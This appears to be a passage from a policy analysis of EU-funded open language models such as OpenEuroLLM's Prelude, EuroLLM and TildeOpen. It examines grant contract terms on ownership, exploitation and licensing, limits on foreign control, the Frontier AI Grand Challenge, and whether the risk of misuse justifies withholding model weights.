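Critics have doubted from the start that OpenEuroLLM has enough money. Meyer called its budget a pittance beside the first $100 billion for Stargate, an American AI infrastructure project. That sum is about 2,600 times OpenEuroLLM's budget. Sarlin replied that the consortium was building a foundation for other companies' products, not a rival to ChatGPT, which did not take billions. Prelude supports that reply for a model of 9 billion parameters, but it doesn't show that the same money can produce a model close to the best.

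Others objected to the number of partners. Anastasia Stasenko, co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, asked whether more than 20 organisations could be as focused as a single private company. Sarlin told TNW that the alternative was many small, fragmented projects, and Jadidi pointed out that open-source projects often have many contributors. EuroLLM's group, which had nine partners when OpenEuroLLM began, finished a larger model ten months before Prelude. But EuroLLM-22B was trained on only 4 trillion tokens, and the two models needed about the same amount of computation, which grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. EuroLLM's developers had also started earlier. Prelude's delay could be due to the size of the consortium, the shortage of computing time or both.

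The two projects also overlap. André Martins, a leader of EuroLLM, complained in 2025 that OpenEuroLLM had taken a name already in use, and hoped the groups would not repeat existing work. The two groups have since worked together on a synthetic dataset for languages with little text.

Another objection is that Prelude isn't very European, because it closely follows the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3. But that design is a published plan for how the calculations fit together, and Alibaba cannot withdraw it or use it to control the model. The consortium trained the weights and made the tokenizer itself. Hardware is a more serious dependence. Leonardo runs on Nvidia chips, as Sedlák notes in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*, and every new training run needs such chips. Much of the English data also came from American groups, but the consortium already has its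 copies. Hajič told TechCrunch that even if the model were only good rather than the best, Europe would have one "with all the components based in Europe", which is true of the work but not of the chips.

The hardest objection to answer is that better models are available for free. A company that wants the best German from a model of this size would probably do better with Qwen3.5 9B, and one with more computing power can download larger, stronger models. Prelude is the better choice for users who need to document the training data, study how the model developed or build a successor, but fewer organisations have these needs. The case for public funding is therefore stronger for the data, code and expertise that a project leaves behind than for any one model, because models soon go out of date.

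### Evidence of use

There is little evidence yet that companies or public bodies rely on these models. Prelude came out only days ago and is unsuitable as an assistant until the instruction-tuned version is released. Cornelißen found that others had already posted adapted versions on Hugging Face, but such early versions are weak evidence of demand. One of them, birgermoell's *OELLM 9B 256K SFT*, came from an OpenEuroLLM experiment. A sister project, LLMs4EU, has EU funding to adapt the consortium's models for particular uses, so its work will not be evidence of independent demand either.

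EuroLLM has had longer to find users. The American chipmaker Nvidia has offered the 9-billion-parameter version in its online catalogue since May 2025 (NVIDIA, *eurollm-9b-instruct*, 2025). The listing makes the model easier to try but does not show how many organisations use it. Better evidence of use would be a public body or company running one of these models in a regular service, or an outside team training a new model from the released data and code.

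## The case for keeping commercial and security control

The first argument for keeping control is that the EU does not cover all of a project's costs. OpenEuroLLM's partners, for example, had to find between a quarter and half of their eligible costs elsewhere. A company is less likely to pay its share if competitors can download the result for free. American and Chinese companies can download it too, and some results may be too sensitive to share outside Europe. The EU's grant contracts largely allow for these concerns, but its recent funding for language models has mostly favoured open release.

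### The commercial argument

Co-funding costs a company more than the headline rates suggest. In OpenEuroLLM's call, the European Commission set overheads such as rent and administration at a flat 7% of eligible direct costs and reimbursed only part of that amount. A company must cover the rest, plus any overheads above 7%. If its grant and project revenues together exceed its costs, the Commission also deducts the surplus.

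Suppose a large company has €2 million of eligible costs and gets €1 million back. It can recover the other €1 million only by using or selling what it has built. If its rivals get the same model on the same day without paying for the training, they can charge customers less.

A free licence may also help large foreign companies more than European ones. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of Europe's cloud market. Under Apache 2.0, any of them could host Prelude and sell access to it without paying the consortium, probably at a price a small European company could not match. Nvidia already offers EuroLLM in its catalogue.

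Some public funders care more about building companies than about publishing models. SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a frontier AI competition that offers up to three finalists as much as €15.5 million each. It wants them to raise private capital and become major technology companies. With that aim, the public's return comes mainly from the companies' growth.

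In *Open science and intellectual property rights*, a study for the Commission, de la Cueva and Méndez (2022) gave the sovereignty argument some support. They called protecting knowledge "an important step" towards EU goals such as strategic autonomy, the ability to act without depending on others. But they argued that funders should reject the closure of publicly funded results by default and accept it only on grounds from a fixed list. Annex 5 is much looser, because its grounds for keeping data closed are only examples.

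De la Cueva and Méndez also said that more data was needed to support the idea that stronger intellectual property rights produce more innovation. The commercial argument is plausible, but nobody has shown how many companies would refuse to join a project because of an open licence.

### What beneficiaries may keep, and what they must do with it

Horizon Europe's contract already gives companies most of the commercial control they could ask for. The beneficiaries that produce a result own it. They must protect it where protection is possible and justified, taking its commercial prospects into account. They may sell or license it, and may grant an exclusive licence if the other partners concerned have waived their access rights. Without that waiver, partners can use each other's results on fair and reasonable terms.

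Under the version of Annex 5 used by EIT, beneficiaries must also make their "best efforts" to exploit their results, either themselves or through others, for up to four years after the project ends. If nobody has exploited a result within a year, they must look for interested parties on the Horizon Results Platform, an EU website, unless the granting authority agrees otherwise. A company therefore can't simply abandon a model it trained with a grant, but it can sell access to the model for years without publishing the weights.

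Joint owners have less freedom to publish than a sole owner. Unless they agree otherwise, each may grant outsiders only non-exclusive licences without a right to sub-license, and must give the other owners 45 days' notice and fair compensation. Apache 2.0 allows sub-licensing, and a free release brings in no money to compensate the other owners. A university that owns a model jointly with a company would therefore normally need the company's agreement to release it under that licence.

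The Digital Europe Programme's standard contract, the European Commission's *DEP MGA* (2023), has the same rule on who owns results and the same four-year duty, but defines exploitation more narrowly. Horizon Europe counts use in further research, whereas Digital Europe counts only "further innovation and deployment activities". If only researchers used Prelude, OpenEuroLLM's partners might not meet their duty. They need companies or public bodies to use it as well.

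Digital Europe also gives companies less control over publication. The granting authority may distribute non-sensitive results to the public, including through open-access portals, for information, publicity and dissemination. The wording is broad enough to cover a model's weights, though the drafters probably had reports and videos in mind.

### When the EU can stop a licence

In some Horizon Europe calls, the EU reserves the right to object when a beneficiary wants to transfer a result, or license it exclusively, to an organisation outside the EU and the countries associated with the programme. The beneficiary must notify the granting authority in advance, and the authority then has 60 days to object if it considers the deal contrary to EU interests. This right lasts until four years after the project ends.

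An open licence is not exclusive, so this clause does not stop it. The EU could use the clause to block the sale of exclusive rights in a model to one American company, but not to prevent a free release to all of them. This distinction makes some sense because European users can still use a model after an open release, which an exclusive licence would prevent.

The stricter clause applies where a call restricts participation for strategic or security reasons. Beneficiaries then need prior approval to license results to anyone in an ineligible country, or to a European company controlled by such a country or its companies. In their request, they must describe the recipient in detail, explain how it might use the result and assess the effect on the EU's interests. They can't do this for an open licence, because they don't know in advance who will use the model.

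The Digital Europe contract contains this clause too, and the Commission activated it for OpenEuroLLM's call. An annex to the call document describes the restriction as covering "transfers and exclusive licensing", which would not restrict open licences. But the clause in the standard contract covers all licences, and a contract normally takes precedence over a summary of it. Under the contract's wording, the consortium needed approval to release Prelude worldwide. Either the Commission accepted the release, the project's own agreement differs from the standard one, or both sides read the clause as covering only exclusive licences.

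The Commission could have avoided the problem by using an optional clause in the Digital Europe contract, which requires beneficiaries to publish their results online under open-source licences to ensure continuity or interoperability. Although the project description in OpenEuroLLM's call asked for an open model, the Commission chose contract terms that suit a restricted one, leaving out this clause and applying the licensing limits.

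The call's rules on first exploitation are also awkward for an open model. The partners must produce a significant amount of products or services in eligible countries using their results, and the first exploitation must take place there. Once the weights are online, a company in California can start building on them as soon as one in Prague. These rules bind only the partners, so a partner could comply by launching a European service before or alongside the release.

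### Foreign owners among the partners

The same call restricted who could receive the money. A company controlled by an ineligible country, or by a company based in one, could take part only if it guaranteed that its participation would not harm the EU's security interests. The authorities of the country where the participant was based had to approve the guarantee before the Commission assessed it.

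AMD bought Silo AI for $665 million, according to Kowatek. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform lists a Finnish company called Silo GenAI Oy, which appears to be AMD Silo AI's legal entity, among OpenEuroLLM's participants. If AMD controls Silo GenAI Oy, the call's rules required a guarantee. The EU would then have treated American ownership as a risk to manage rather than a reason for exclusion.

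The licensing limits look odd in this case because the consortium would need approval to grant a private licence to AMD, an American third party, yet AMD can download Prelude like anyone else. An open release also protects Europeans if a foreign owner later wants to withdraw a result. Prelude's weights are now public under Apache 2.0, so no partner can take them back.

The Commission has taken a similar approach to the large AI computing facilities it plans to fund. According to *EU AI facility projects open to foreign participants* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Commission will accept foreign investors as long as Europeans hold the majority and no high-risk suppliers take part.

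### Earning money from an open model

Supporters of open release reply that a company can make money from a model it has given away by hosting it, adapting it to a customer's data or selling support. The grant contracts count providing a service as exploitation, so this work helps to fulfil the four-year duty. Use by other companies can count too, because beneficiaries may exploit results indirectly through licensing. A consortium that only uploaded its weights would find it harder to claim it had made its best efforts.

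Under Apache 2.0 the partners can sell products based on the model, but so can everyone else. Open models can clearly earn money, but the companies that paid for the training may not be the ones to earn it. A company with loyal customers or specialist data has a good chance, whereas one whose only asset is the model does not.

Another reply is that researchers can file a patent first and publish afterwards. This works for a new training method or chip design, but it is much less useful for weights, which are a file of numbers. A company protects weights mainly by keeping them secret, which it can't do once they are published. De la Cueva and Méndez called trade secrets incompatible with open science. Openness therefore does conflict with commercial control of weights, although a company can compromise by publishing the weights and keeping other things secret.

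### TildeOpen as a middle course

Tilde, a Latvian company that sells machine translation and chatbots, made this kind of compromise with TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. It trained the model after winning the Large AI Grand Challenge, an EU competition for start-ups and smaller companies. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports that the four winners, chosen from 94 proposals, shared €1 million and eight million GPU hours on the LUMI and Leonardo supercomputers.

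The release terms were loose. Winners had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, and then had to either release it under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. A licence that forbids commercial use is not open source in the usual sense, and winners that published their findings instead could keep the weights private.

Tilde did more than the minimum by publishing both the weights and a paper about them. Its share of the prize was two million GPU hours on LUMI, and the model would not have been possible without those hours, according to LUMI. Bergmanis and colleagues report that training took about 1.5 million of them on 768 AMD chips.

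Bergmanis and colleagues describe TildeOpen as open-weight, a more modest promise than OpenEuroLLM's "truly open". Their paper names the main public datasets and gives the exact thresholds for filtering out bad text, so another team could build a similar corpus. Reproducing the same corpus would be difficult because Tilde also used its own lists of websites to exclude.

The compromise suits Tilde's business. In tests against three models of similar size, TildeOpen was the best at judging grammar, scoring 99.0% against the next best model's 96.7%. On a translated test of general knowledge it scored 59.9%, well behind the best rival's 69.3%. Tilde has given away a model that is strong in its customers' languages, but it can still charge for translation services and for versions adapted to a customer's needs. Public support came mostly as computing time, so Tilde also had less of its own money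 to recover than if it had rented the chips.

### A stricter competition for a larger model

The EU asked for more openness in its next competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the Commission and EuroHPC launched in February 2026 for a model with at least 400 billion parameters. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), the model must follow open-science principles, including open weights and architecture. Only companies based in the EU and under EU control could enter, so an AMD subsidiary would not have qualified. A private company had to lead, but academic partners were allowed.

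| Scheme | Public support | Limits on foreign control | What the winner must release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI Grand Challenge (winners in 2024) | €1 million and eight million GPU hours, shared by four companies | Open to European start-ups and smaller companies | The model, under a licence that may be non-commercial, or the research findings |
| OpenEuroLLM's call (2024) | Up to €25 million, covering 50% or 75% of costs | Foreign-controlled companies need a security guarantee | Weights, algorithms and anonymised training data |
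| Frontier AI Grand Challenge (2026) | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year | Companies must be under EU control | Open weights and architecture |

The European Commission has become stricter about who receives support, but not about who can use the model. It says it expects open models that public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe can use (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026), but open weights will be available to everyone else too. The announcements do not require the winner to release its training data, so it may be able to keep its most valuable datasets private.

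Companies were willing to compete on these terms. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* encouraged small technology companies to apply and listed broad community access to the model among the conditions. EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, won the challenge, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Domyn (2026) describes itself as a leader in "sovereign AI" for highly regulated industries and has committed to an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. The model is planned to have about 500 billion parameters and to be released in 2027, according to 葉 (2026) in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*.

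Domyn is a useful test of whether openness drives investors away. Its promise of an open model did not stop it from raising about $1.1 billion two months after it won (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*). But about 90% of the sum was debt, and it was for expanding a supercomputer, which a lender can value without judging whether anyone will pay for the model. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said that European AI needs more investment and that European companies need persuading to use European systems.

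### Misuse

Developers cannot recall open weights. If a company discovers that its model gives useful help with fraud or hacking, it can shut down a hosted version, but not the copies on other people's computers. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its refusals, although Prelude, as a base model, has none.

This is a weak argument for keeping Prelude closed. People can already download models that are at least as capable, such as Qwen3.5 9B, so withholding Prelude would do little to stop anyone who wants to misuse a model.

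EU funders have not treated misuse as a reason to withhold weights in these schemes. In OpenEuroLLM's call, the Commission asked for safety testing and an ethics review but still made the weights a deliverable. The call's security restriction depends on where a user is based and who controls that user, so it would not stop a criminal inside the EU. To hold back a dangerous model, the Commission can attach a security recommendation to a project under both standard contracts, and the partners may then need written approval before they disclose sensitive information.

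The question will be harder for EUROPA because the Commission wants the model to outperform the best existing systems. If it does, the Commission can no longer argue that equally capable models are already available. The launch announcements for the competition mention no exception to open weights for dangerous capabilities.
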